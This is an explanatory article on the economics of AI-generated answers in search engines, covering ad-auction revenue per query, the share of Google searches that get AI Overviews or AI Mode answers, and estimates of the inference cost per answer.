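# AI-generated answers in search engines and the cost of inference per query

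## How a search engine earns and spends money on a query

A search engine finds web pages that match what a person types. Google runs the largest one, and Microsoft's Bing is one of its rivals. For most of their history, these engines answered a query with a ranked list of links and sometimes a few advertisements. This is called a keyword search. Many engines now also show an AI answer, which a language model writes in response to the query. A language model is a program trained to predict and generate text.

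Search engines are free to use because advertisers pay for them. Generating text takes far more computation than listing links, and some observers expected AI answers to ruin the business when they first appeared. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated that putting a model like ChatGPT's into search would move $30 billion of Google's profit to suppliers of computing hardware.

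### From the crawl to the list of links

Most of the work behind a search happens before anyone searches. Google explains in its guide for site owners that no central registry of web pages exists, so its crawler, Googlebot, finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited. Googlebot downloads each page's text, images and video, and runs its JavaScript, since many sites use JavaScript to load content. Indexing software then groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page in each group, and stores information about it, such as its language and country. Google does not promise to index every page it processes, but its index covers hundreds of billions of pages.

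When somebody types "bicycle repair shops", a different set of programs handles the query. Patel and Ahmad (2023) call this layer the query processor in *Peeling The Onion's Layers*. It corrects the spelling, adds related terms, pulls matching entries from the index, and reorders them according to the searcher's location, device and history, so a searcher in Paris gets different shops from one in Hong Kong. Several small machine-learning models already did this work in 2023, on ordinary processors and on Google's own AI chips. The work has to be quick because a delay of a few hundred milliseconds significantly affects how much people search.

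Crawling and indexing run continuously. The company operating the search engine pays for them, and for the engineers who maintain the system, however many queries it receives. Retrieval, ranking and ad selection happen for every query, so each search adds a little processor time and electricity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns investors in its annual report for 2025 that the cost of running its technical infrastructure is "generally less variable" and may not change in line with revenue.

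### The advertising auction

Google sells advertising space, separate from the ordinary results, through an auction that it runs for every search. It does not accept payment for a higher place among the ordinary results. Google's *The ad auction* uses a search for "pizza delivery" as an example. The system finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and drops any that are ineligible, such as ads aimed at another country. It then removes those whose Ad Rank is below a minimum and puts the rest in order. Ad Rank is a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and of the page behind it, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number.

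Advertisers generally pay for each click, and the amount is called the cost per click. The winning advertiser usually pays less than its bid because Google charges only the amount needed to clear the minimum and beat the Ad Rank of the competitor immediately below.

Google's real Ad Rank formula has more inputs, but suppose it were just the bid multiplied by a quality score. Pizzeria A bids $2.00 with a quality of 0.9 and scores 1.8. Pizzeria B bids $3.00 with a quality of 0.5 and scores 1.5. A takes the top position despite its lower bid and pays about $1.67 for a click, the bid it needed to match B's score (1.5 divided by 0.9). Nobody ranks below B, so it pays the reserve price, which is $1.00 if the minimum Ad Rank is 0.5. Without B, A would have paid 56 cents, which shows why the number of strong rivals matters so much.

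Many searches attract no eligible ad. Few businesses bid for a search about the capital of Mongolia, for example, because the person searching is probably not about to spend money, unlike someone looking for pizza delivery. The minimum can also vary with the searcher's location and device and with the topic, according to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, so searches about weddings and basket-weaving classes may have different thresholds. Patel and Ahmad quoted a statement from Google that, over the previous four years, 80 percent of searches had shown no ads at the top of the results, and fewer than 5 percent had shown four text ads there. These figures exclude ads lower on the page, so the share of searches with no ads anywhere must have been somewhat smaller. A minority of searches probably earns most of the money and pays for the others.

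Alphabet reports the yearly change in two quantities that together explain its search revenue: paid clicks, which are clicks on ads, and cost per click, which is the revenue from clicks divided by their number. In 2025 paid clicks rose 6 percent and cost per click rose 7 percent. Their combined growth of about 13 percent matches the growth in "Google Search & other" revenue, which reached $224.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8 percent and cost per click rose 4 percent, according to Alphabet's filing as reported in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). This is consistent with the 12 percent growth in search revenue, to $63.35 billion, reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

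These figures don't measure revenue from individual searches, because they include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play and count clicks, not queries. Revenue per query is advertising revenue divided by the number of searches, which equals the average number of ad clicks per search times the cost per click. It can fall while total revenue rises if people search more but click on fewer ads per search.

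### Paying for traffic

Google also pays browser makers, phone makers, mobile carriers and other distribution partners to give people access to its search engine. Alphabet includes these payments in its traffic acquisition costs, which came to $59.9 billion in 2025, or 20.3 percent of its advertising revenue. That total also includes payments to Google Network partners, which are outside websites and apps that display ads Google sells.

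The Network partners keep most of what advertisers spend on their pages, so the 20.3 percent is a poor measure of what a search costs. Network revenue was $29.8 billion in 2025. If the partners received more than half of that, distribution payments were less than about $45 billion, or at most a fifth of Search & other revenue.

A distribution payment is usually a revenue share. The partner makes Google the default search engine and gets a percentage of the ad revenue from the queries that arrive that way. These payments totalled more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*, a summary of the US government's antitrust case. Patel and Ahmad estimate the payment to Apple alone at about $20 billion.

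*United States v. Google LLC* has changed the terms on which Google can buy this traffic. In the remedies opinion, Mehta (2025) described default placements as the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine and held that Google's agreements had harmed competition. The court ordered Google to stop making such deals exclusive but did not prohibit the payments, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The judgment published by the U.S. Department of Justice also limits agreements about the placement of Google's search, Chrome and AI apps to one year.

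A search engine owes a large revenue share only when a search earns a lot. If a query from an iPhone shows no ads, Google owes Apple nothing for it. But the cost of computing an AI answer does not depend on how much the query earns.

### What an AI answer adds

A single page may not fully answer a question such as whether a heat pump or a gas boiler is better for a small flat and what each would cost to run. For such questions, Google uses a technique called query fan-out, which Search Engine Journal described from an interview with Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search. The software splits the question into several narrower ones, perhaps one on installation and one on energy prices, searches for all of them in parallel, and merges the results into one answer. Each narrower search goes through retrieval and ranking, so one question sets off several searches.

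The engine then places passages from the retrieved pages in the model's input, next to the question, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. Without this step, called grounding, the model would have to rely on what it learned during training, which can be out of date or wrong.

Inference means running a model, after it has been trained, to produce output. The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Patel and Ahmad's conversions imply about four characters per token. The chips can process many input tokens at once, but output is slower because the model generates one token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next. An answer of 350 tokens takes about 350 runs. The inference cost per query therefore grows with the length of the retrieved passages, the length of the answer and the size of the model.

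Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so search engines use chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from Nvidia, and Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs).

In early 2023, response time severely limited how much a model could read and write for each query. Patel and Ahmad calculated that PaLM, then a leading Google model, could take in about 60 tokens (a sentence or two) and write about 20 (one short sentence) if it ran across 64 TPUs and had to respond within two seconds. A single web page can run to thousands of tokens. Search engines also quickly learned to keep answers short. Patel and Ahmad counted about 350 output tokens per answer in 84 examples from Bing's first AI answers, compared with the 2,000 they had assumed for a ChatGPT response.

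Finally the engine attaches links to the sources, displays the text, and on some searches places ads around or inside it.

AI answers replace almost none of the older search machinery. The judge in the antitrust case wrote in 2024, as quoted by MLex, that AI "cannot replace the fundamental building blocks of search", in which he included crawling, indexing and ranking. A grounded answer needs a good index as much as a list of links does, so generating one adds to the cost of a keyword search. Alphabet expects its infrastructure costs to rise significantly, and one reason it gives is that AI products need more computing power than its older ones.

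### AI Overviews, AI Mode and standalone assistants

The cost also depends on the product. Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers placed above the ordinary results, do not appear on every search. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google designed them for queries where they can add something to the usual results. Google therefore controls how many it pays for.

Google launched AI Mode, its conversational search, across the United States in May 2025. Every query gets an AI answer, and users can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode makes heavy use of fan-out, which Google described as "issuing a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf" (quoted in Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*). Follow-up questions also add cost, because the model usually has to process the earlier turns of the conversation again to interpret the new question.

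A standalone assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, is a separate product that can search the web when needed. Many requests to an assistant, such as rewriting an email, involve no search at all. Assistants can also earn money from subscriptions, such as Google One, through which Google sells access to its most capable Gemini models. Gemini had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

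The two search products are no longer clearly separate. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode". A person may start with an ordinary search, read the overview, and ask a follow-up in AI Mode, which makes it harder to say what counts as one query.

### Average cost and marginal cost

The margin on a query is its revenue minus its cost, but "cost per query" can mean two things.

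Patel and Ahmad's 2023 figures for revenue and cost per query are averages. They took an estimate of 320,000 Google searches per second and divided Google's 2022 search revenue of $162.45 billion by the year's total searches to get 1.61 cents of revenue per query. They then applied the operating margin of Google's whole services business, about 34 percent, to get a cost of 1.06 cents. That business also includes YouTube and Pixel phones, so the number is rough. More importantly, the 1.06 cents includes a share of all the business's costs, such as the crawler, the payment to Apple and engineers' salaries, so Google would have saved only a small part of it if one person had decided not to search.

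The marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more query. An imaginary search engine handles 1 billion queries a month. It spends $6 million on crawling, indexing and staff, and 0.1 cents on computing for each query. It earns an average of 1.6 cents per query and pays partners 20 percent of its revenue. It then adds an AI answer to every search, at 0.3 cents each. In the last column, the answers also attract 100 million more queries, which each earn half as much as the others.

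| | Keyword search only | AI answer on every query | AI answers and 100 million more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $16.0m | $16.0m | $16.8m |
| Crawling, indexing, staff | $6.0m | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Retrieval, ranking, auction | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Inference for AI answers | none | $3.0m | $3.3m |
| Traffic acquisition costs | $3.2m | $3.2m | $3.4m |
| Profit | $5.8m | $2.8m | $3.0m |
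| Average cost per query | 1.02 cents | 1.32 cents | 1.25 cents |

With AI answers in place, an additional query earns 0.8 cents and costs 0.56 cents: 0.1 for the search, 0.3 for the answer and 0.16 for the partner. It therefore adds 0.24 cents to profit. Comparing its revenue with the average cost of a query, 1.32 cents, would wrongly suggest a loss of about half a cent. If the additional queries carried no ads, each would lose 0.4 cents.

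The marginal figure can be misleading in the opposite direction. Each additional query is profitable, yet the engine is worse off than before it introduced AI answers, because it also pays for answers on the billion searches it would have had anyway. To recover that $3 million, it would need 1.25 billion additional queries, more than doubling its traffic, or it could show AI answers on fewer searches.

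The marginal cost of an answer also depends on the time span considered. If a chip would otherwise sit idle at night, one more answer costs little beyond electricity. If the chips are busy all day, the company must buy more or take capacity from something else, such as a paying cloud customer. The company can therefore treat the price of a chip as a fixed cost this week, but must count it as part of the cost of each additional answer when planning next year's data centres.

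## How many searches now get an AI-generated answer

A search engine's total spending on AI answers depends on how many it generates. Published figures measure the spread of these answers in three different ways. Availability is the number of countries where the engine offers them. Reach is the number of people who see at least one in a given period, usually a month. Coverage is the share of searches that show one.

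The number of AI answers a search engine has to pay for is its coverage, the share of searches that get an AI answer, multiplied by the number of searches. Reach can't replace coverage in this calculation, because it counts a person who sees one AI answer in a month the same as a person who sees two hundred. Availability can also be misleading. AI Overviews were available in Iceland in 2025, but in *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found them on only 7.4 percent of the searches they ran there, compared with 67 percent in the United States. Google's announcements mostly give reach, so the estimates of coverage below come from researchers and marketing-data firms that run or record searches themselves.

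### From a voluntary test to a single search page

Google began testing AI-generated answers in May 2023 with the Search Generative Experience, which was open to people who signed up through Search Labs. According to Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, the test was first available in the United States, in English, on Chrome for desktop and in the Google app, and only certain types of query could get an answer. Google extended it to India at the end of August, as Kumar (2023) announced in *Bringing Search Labs and generative AI experiences to Search in India*. In March 2024 Google began showing the answers to some people who had not signed up, according to Search Engine Land.

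*Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced the full launch of Google's AI-generated answers on 14 May 2024, under the name AI Overviews. Everyone in the United States would now get them without asking. Reid, who heads Google Search, expected hundreds of millions of users to have access that week and more than a billion by the end of the year, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*.

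Aral and colleagues ran searches in 243 countries and territories and found AI Overviews in 7 of them in 2024 and 229 in 2025. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba were among those still without them. AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users by July 2025, and Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the number at more than 2.5 billion a month the following May.

AI Mode followed a similar path about a year behind. Google expanded it globally in October 2025, five months after its American launch. It had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and more than 1 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. These two figures can't be compared to measure growth, because someone who opens AI Mode once a month counts as a monthly user but, on most days, not as a daily one. A better sign of growth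 is Google's statement that the number of AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. In July 2026 Pichai still put AI Mode's reach at above 1 billion.

PPC Land reported that in December 2025 Google began testing a button on phones that took people from an AI Overview straight into AI Mode. The link went live worldwide on 19 May 2026, and AI Mode keeps the earlier question as context. Google also redesigned the search box to accept longer questions, images, files and browser tabs, and attaching one of these opens AI Mode directly, according to a story in TechYes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026). By November, Haynes's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) described AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as becoming one product.

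The merger matters for cost because each AI Overview now lets users continue into AI Mode, where every query gets an AI answer. In October 2026, AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, and the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

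### Which searches get an AI Overview

Google has acknowledged limiting AI Overviews on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. It does not publish detailed rules, so outsiders have to run queries and count how many return an AI Overview.

The largest recent count, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), found AI Overviews on 7,583 of 55,393 Google searches, or 13.7 percent. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers collected the searches that Google Trends listed as trending in the United States, in 19 subject categories. Their software typed each one into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser with no history or cookies, and looked for the AI Overview icon on the results page.

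AI Overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of questions and 9.5 percent of other searches. Questions made up less than 8 percent of the sample but received 36 percent of the AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues counted a search as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how", "who" or "is". AI Overviews appeared on 84.3 percent of searches starting with "how", 73.4 percent of those starting with "why" and 47.9 percent of those starting with "who", which often ask for a single name.

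Longer searches also got AI answers more often. Even among searches that were not questions, the rate rose from 3.4 percent for two words to 38.7 percent for six or more. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same pattern in real Google searches made in March 2025 by members of a research panel, apparently the Pew Research Center's. Searches with more words, a question or a full sentence produced AI Overviews significantly more often.

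*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Google's software reacts to the wording of a search or to what the person wants to know. The study took 1,000 questions that people had asked, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and had a language model turn them into keywords ("first cell phone call"). AI Overviews appeared on 86.2 percent of the questions and 76.5 percent of the keyword versions. That difference of about 10 points is much smaller than the 55-point gap between questions and other searches in Xu and colleagues' data. Most of the larger gap probably comes from the subject matter, since people who type a question usually want something explained, while people who type two words often want a score or a website.

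Aral and colleagues directly measured how often navigational searches, those aimed at a particular site, get an AI Overview. In 2025, 12 percent did worldwide, compared with 37 percent of searches phrased as statements and 60 percent of searches phrased as questions.

The evidence on politics is less clear. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 7.5 percent of trending searches about politics and 9.6 percent of those about law and government. They took this as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices by Google, although the rate for health, also a sensitive topic, was 26.6 percent. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 93.8 percent of their political queries. Both results can be right if trending political searches are mostly short and about that day's news, while a list compiled for a study covers long-running controversies. In that case, the low rate in the trending data has more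 to do with how recent the topics are and how the searches are worded than with politics.

The rate can jump even for fast-moving news. On 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II mission left for the Moon, AI Overviews appeared on 32.1 percent of the day's trending searches.

### Counting queries or counting searches

Two sound surveys of the same engine on the same day can produce very different coverage figures. Suppose an engine receives 1,000 searches in a day for 100 distinct queries, and its rules for showing AI answers don't change.

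| Type of query | Distinct queries | Searches for each | Total searches | AI answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of websites | 2 | 240 | 480 | No |
| Short topics, such as "weather" | 18 | 15 | 270 | No |
| Common questions | 30 | 5 | 150 | Yes |
| Rare, long questions | 50 | 2 | 100 | Yes |
| All | 100 | | 1,000 | |

A researcher who tries each of 100 distinct queries once finds AI answers on 80 of them and reports 80 percent coverage. Another who records 1,000 searches as people make them finds AI answers on 250 and reports 25 percent. Rare questions make up half of the distinct queries but only a tenth of the searches. The 25 percent figure matters for the engine's computing bill because the engine writes 250 answers for those 1,000 searches, assuming it stores none for reuse.

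The trending data show a mild version of this effect. Many queries trended on several days or in several categories, so the 55,393 searches covered only 32,608 distinct queries. When Xu and colleagues weighted each distinct query equally, coverage rose from 13.69 to 16.03 percent, because repeated queries were less likely to get an AI Overview. Neither figure reflects search volume, since a query enters a daily list once whether ten thousand or ten million people typed it.

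When the same query came up again on a later day, Google made the same choice to show or omit an AI Overview 96 percent of the time. But only 0.06 percent of the repeated answers matched the previous one word for word, so Google can't have been reusing many answers from one day to the next.

The 13.7 percent figure is probably so far below most other estimates mainly because trending searches are unusual. Sports alone made up 51 percent of them. Grossman and colleagues also tested a set of trending queries and found AI Overviews on just 8.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent across their main benchmark of 11,500 queries. Neither weighting nor the shortage of questions can explain the gap. At the rates Xu and colleagues found, a sample would have to be about 61 percent questions to reach 43 percent coverage.

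The 65.6 percent figure is no better as an estimate of ordinary use, because the benchmark includes 1,000 debate questions and 1,000 requests for explanations of complex subjects. Grossman and colleagues prefer the figure for a subset of 5,000 queries from real users, which was 51.5 percent in December 2025. Those queries come from a collection published in 2020, so they can't show whether people have since started typing longer questions because they expect an AI answer.

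### How fast coverage has grown

Coverage can rise because the engine answers more of the same searches or because people search differently. To isolate the first cause, Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. Coverage rose from 42 to 67 percent in the United States, and it also rose in all six other countries that had AI Overviews in both years. Since the queries were the same, Google must have changed its rules or its technology.

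The sharpest change was in Covid queries, where the share with an AI Overview rose from 1 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. Aral and colleagues connect this with the executive order on online speech that Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term. However, they have only two snapshots, taken a year apart, so they cannot date the change, and Google may instead have become more confident in its answers. The share for shopping queries roughly tripled from 5 percent in 2024 but remained far below the share for general knowledge queries.

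Companies that sell data to marketers measure coverage more often, but each uses its own list of queries. SQ Magazine reports that Semrush, which tracks more than 10 million search terms, found AI Overviews on 6.5 percent of them in January 2025, 24.6 percent in July and 15.7 percent in November. Nearly 60 percent of those terms get 100 searches a month or fewer, so the list resembles the one in the example above, where every distinct query counts once. BrightEdge, another tracking firm, put coverage at 31 percent in February 2025, almost five times Semrush's figure for January, and at 48 percent a year later.

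By the summer of 2026, the trackers' estimates were closer together. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) puts the share of Google searches with AI Overviews at about 43 percent according to Similarweb, up from about 15 percent, and about 48 percent according to Semrush. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* cites a slightly lower figure from Similarweb's annual report, nearly four in ten US searches.

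| Source | Date | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 2024 | Fixed set of 12,000, run in the US | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | The same set | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 from real users | 51.5% |
| BrightEdge | February 2026 | Its own list | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending in the US | 13.7% |
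| Similarweb | July 2026 | Its own data | 43% |
| Semrush | July 2026 | Its own list | 48% |

Coverage in Semrush's series fell by a third between July and November 2025. Google may have cut coverage, or the fall may reflect a change in Semrush's keyword list.

Google handles about 16 billion searches a day, according to Aral and colleagues. If Similarweb's 43 percent held worldwide, Google would be generating nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day. In 2023, Patel and Ahmad used a search count equivalent to almost 28 billion a day. Unless people searched far more in 2022 than they do now, that count was too high, and Google's revenue per query was well above the 1.61 cents Patel and Ahmad calculated.

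### How close any engine is to answering every search

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tested Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu on about 500 queries in Chinese and about 500 in English. Baidu produced an AI answer for 82.0 percent of the Chinese queries and 4.0 percent of the English ones. Google produced one for 97.6 percent of the Chinese queries and 97.0 percent of the English ones.

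The audit's Google figures are too high to describe ordinary traffic, since every tracker finds AI answers on less than half of searches. Google's rate was above 90 percent in every topic the audit covered, so the queries were probably nearly all requests for information, with few of the everyday searches for websites and sports scores. The comparison between the two engines is more informative, because the audit used the same queries for both. Baidu's rate was about 16 points lower than Google's on the Chinese queries.

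Aral and colleagues note that Microsoft built answers from its assistant, Copilot, into Bing in 2025. That shows the answers are available but not how often they appear, and Bing's coverage could be anywhere between Iceland's level and Google's.

Based on Similarweb's two figures, roughly 47 to 50 percent of searches in Google's ordinary traffic get an AI answer. The total is about 47 percent if AI Overviews appear on 43 percent of searches outside AI Mode, and AI Mode handles another 6.8 percent. It is about 50 percent if both figures are shares of all searches and no search counts in both. The AI Overviews figure dates from July and the AI Mode figure from October, so the true total may be somewhat higher by now.

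The remaining half includes many searches where an AI answer would be little use, such as typing a site's name to get to the site. Google executives describe a narrower goal. Robby Stein, a vice president for Search, told The Verge in May 2026 that people would "reliably" see an AI Overview if they asked a question in natural language, according to TechYes. Xu and colleagues had found one on about two-thirds of trending questions weeks earlier.

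Google did not make AI Mode the default in May 2026, though search consultant Haynes thought it was getting close, PPC Land reported. Making it the default would give every search an AI answer and roughly double the number Google has to generate. The number of people who see AI answers might hardly change, since more than 2.5 billion already see AI Overviews each month.

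## What one AI-generated answer costs

If Google generates nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day, each additional tenth of a cent per answer adds about $2.5 billion to its yearly bill. Google has never published the cost per answer, so outsiders have to estimate it from the amount of text a model reads and writes and the prices Google charges other companies to use its models.

### The parts of the bill

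The inference cost per query is the cost of the model computation used to answer one search. Query fan-out adds extra searches, so a full estimate has two parts:

Cost of an answer = (input tokens × input cost + (output tokens + reasoning tokens) × output cost) ÷ utilisation + extra searches × cost of a search

Input tokens are everything the model reads, and output tokens are the text the user sees. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are working notes written before the answer that the user usually doesn't see. The chips generate these one at a time, like the visible text, so each one costs as much as a visible token.

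Utilisation is the share of time that chips spend working. A search engine needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some stand idle for the rest of the day. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour and can generate a million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost $1 if the chip is always busy and $2 if it is busy half the time.

Since only some searches get an AI answer, the cost of an average search depends on coverage as well:

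Cost of an average search = cost of a keyword search + coverage × cost of an answer

If a keyword search costs 0.2 cents, an AI-generated answer adds 0.4 cents, and half of searches get one, the average search costs 0.4 cents. Halving the share of searches that get an answer would save as much as halving the cost of each answer.

### Two answers at list prices

Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest Gemini models, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and it bills reasoning tokens as output. A list price has to cover idle time, so a cost estimate based on it needs no separate adjustment for utilisation.

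A short AI Overview would cost 0.21 cents, with 0.12 cents for input and 0.09 cents for output. This assumes that the model does no reasoning, reads 4,000 tokens (about 16,000 characters) of instructions and web passages, and writes 350 tokens, the average that Patel and Ahmad counted in Bing's early answers. The answer needs no extra searches because the engine would have searched its index for the ordinary results anyway.

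An AI Mode answer takes more searches and more tokens. This estimate assumes that the system splits the question into eight further searches, reads 20,000 tokens, reasons for 1,500 tokens and writes 800. The only published estimate of what each search costs is old. Morgan Stanley calculated that a Google search cost roughly a fifth of a cent in 2022, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Inquirer Business (2023). A search inside AI Mode probably costs less, because it doesn't need its own results page or advertising auction.

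The cost of an answer also depends on which model writes it. Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode on 12 November 2026 and also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). This implies that another model, probably a cheaper one, writes the easier overviews. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as fast and cost-efficient, but it costs more than Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists it at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

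| | AI Overview, Flash-Lite | AI Mode, Flash-Lite | AI Mode, Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Visible output tokens | 350 | 800 | 800 |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Extra searches | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of input | 0.12¢ | 0.60¢ | 3.00¢ |
| Cost of output and reasoning | 0.09¢ | 0.58¢ | 1.73¢ |
| Cost of extra searches | none | 1.60¢ | 1.60¢ |
| Total | 0.21¢ | 2.78¢ | 6.33¢ |

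On these assumptions, an AI Mode answer costs about 13 times as much as a short overview from the same model, and about 30 times as much if Hydrogen generates it. Processing the input is the largest part of the Hydrogen cost, at just under half. The hidden reasoning alone costs 1.1 cents, five times as much as the whole overview.

The token counts and the number of searches are both guesses, and the second is less certain. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Explaining AI Mode* that AI Mode splits a question into "many" searches, while a caption on the same page put the number in the thousands. At a fifth of a cent each, 2,000 searches would cost $4 per answer. Google can't be spending that on a free product with more than a billion monthly users, so either an ordinary question triggers far fewer searches or each search costs very little.

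According to Similarweb, AI Overviews appear on about 43 percent of searches and AI Mode handles 6.8 percent. If a keyword search costs 0.2 cents, AI Overviews add an estimated 0.09 cents to the average search and AI Mode on Hydrogen adds 0.43 cents, for a total of 0.72 cents. AI Mode would account for about four-fifths of the added cost.

On these figures, making AI Mode the default would raise the cost of the average search about ninefold, to 6.5 cents. The real increase would be smaller, because someone who types the name of a website doesn't need eight searches and 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and Google could give such queries a shorter answer.

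### Why a list price is only a rough guide

Google's list prices show which parts of an answer are expensive, but for several reasons they differ from what Google itself pays for the computing.

The price of using a model can change when the cost of running it doesn't. Google Cloud's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger model, was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November 2026. Both prices doubled the next day, although there is no evidence that Google's chips became more expensive. The tokens in the AI Mode example would have cost 6.3 cents on Carbon in November and 12.6 cents in December. Gemini 3.8 Flash will also double in price on 1 January 2027, when its introductory offer ends. Google lets small developers use Flash-Lite for free, within limits, and uses what they submit to improve its products.

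Customers also pay different amounts for the same tokens. Google charges half the standard rate for batch jobs, which can wait, and 1.8 times the standard rate for priority service. The tokens in the Hydrogen example would cost 2.4 cents as a batch job, 4.7 cents at the standard rate and 8.5 cents with priority. A search engine can't make people wait, so its work resembles the priority service, but an outside customer with that much volume would get a large discount. Google's volume discounts for enterprise customers don't appear on its price list.

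The gap between price and cost is even wider for searches. Google charges developers $14 per 1,000 grounding searches, or 1.4 cents each, after a free allowance. That is seven times Morgan Stanley's estimate of what a search cost Google in 2022. Google Cloud does not charge for the input tokens that grounding supplies, so part of the 1.4 cents presumably pays for the model to read them. A company that built the AI Mode example with Hydrogen and eight grounding searches would pay about 13 cents, roughly double the total in the table.

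List prices also include a profit margin and the cost of sales and support. For these reasons, Google's own cost per token is probably below the standard rate, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. The list price is a better measure when chips are scarce, because each answer then costs Google the revenue it could have earned from a cloud customer.

### The estimates of 2023

The first widely quoted estimates appeared in February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT became popular and days after Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing. Patel and Ahmad asked what would happen if Google ran ChatGPT on every search.

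Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. They also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), 2,000 tokens per response, and GPUs that were idle half the time and cost $1 an hour each. On those assumptions, OpenAI needed 28,936 GPUs, which cost $694,444 a day to run, or 0.36 cents per response. With no idle time, the cost would have been 0.18 cents per response.

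Patel and Ahmad then multiplied 0.36 cents by Google's searches. At 320,000 searches a second, or about 10.1 trillion a year, the bill would be $36 billion. The 4.1 million GPUs they thought Google would need would also cost about $36 billion a year, at $1 an hour each. They estimated that buying the servers and networking would cost more than $100 billion.

Their figures were 1.61 cents of revenue and 1.06 cents of allocated cost per query, which left Google 0.55 cents of profit. An extra 0.36 cents of cost would have cut that profit by about two-thirds. According to their follow-up, Google's services business would have stayed profitable even in the extreme case where every search got a 2,000-token response, but its profit would have fallen from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion.

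Patel and Ahmad did not expect that case to happen. They wrote that it was "never going to happen" and called it a thought experiment. Four days later Patel and Ahmad cut the estimate to $3 billion with three changes, and most of the reduction can be reproduced:

- Answers of 350 tokens instead of 2,000 reduce $36 billion to $6.3 billion.
- Leaving out the 20 percent of searches that need no language model, such as searches for a particular website, reduces it to $5 billion.
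- Google's own chips, which Patel and Ahmad considered cheaper to run than OpenAI's Nvidia systems, must account for the remaining cut of about 40 percent.

The estimated cost depended mostly on the length of the answer. The $30 billion figure in the original article's subtitle was quoted much more widely than the $3 billion figure.

Morgan Stanley reached a similar total by another method, projecting that Google could face $6 billion in extra expenses by 2024 if an AI like ChatGPT handled half of its queries with 50-word answers. Half of the bank's figure of 3.3 trillion queries is 1.65 trillion, so each answer would cost about 0.36 cents. This matches Patel and Ahmad's figure to the second decimal place, but only by coincidence. They assumed 2,000 tokens per answer, while 50 words is about 70 tokens, so Morgan Stanley's cost per output token was nearly 30 times higher. The bank's assumption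 about coverage has held up better, since roughly half of Google's searches now get an AI answer, though this took longer than the bank expected.

The most repeated comparison came from John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, who told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost 10 times more than a keyword search. He added that fine-tuning would reduce the expense quickly, and called the cost of inference "a couple year problem at worst". The article gives no figures behind the ratio, which fits poorly with its other numbers. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a keyword search at a fifth of a cent, and ten times that is 2 cents, but the bank's projection implies 0.36 cents per answer, less than twice the cost of a keyword search. The two agree only if Hennessy assumed that a keyword search cost about 0.04 cents. That is possible if he meant the marginal cost and Morgan Stanley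 meant an average that includes crawling and other fixed expenses.

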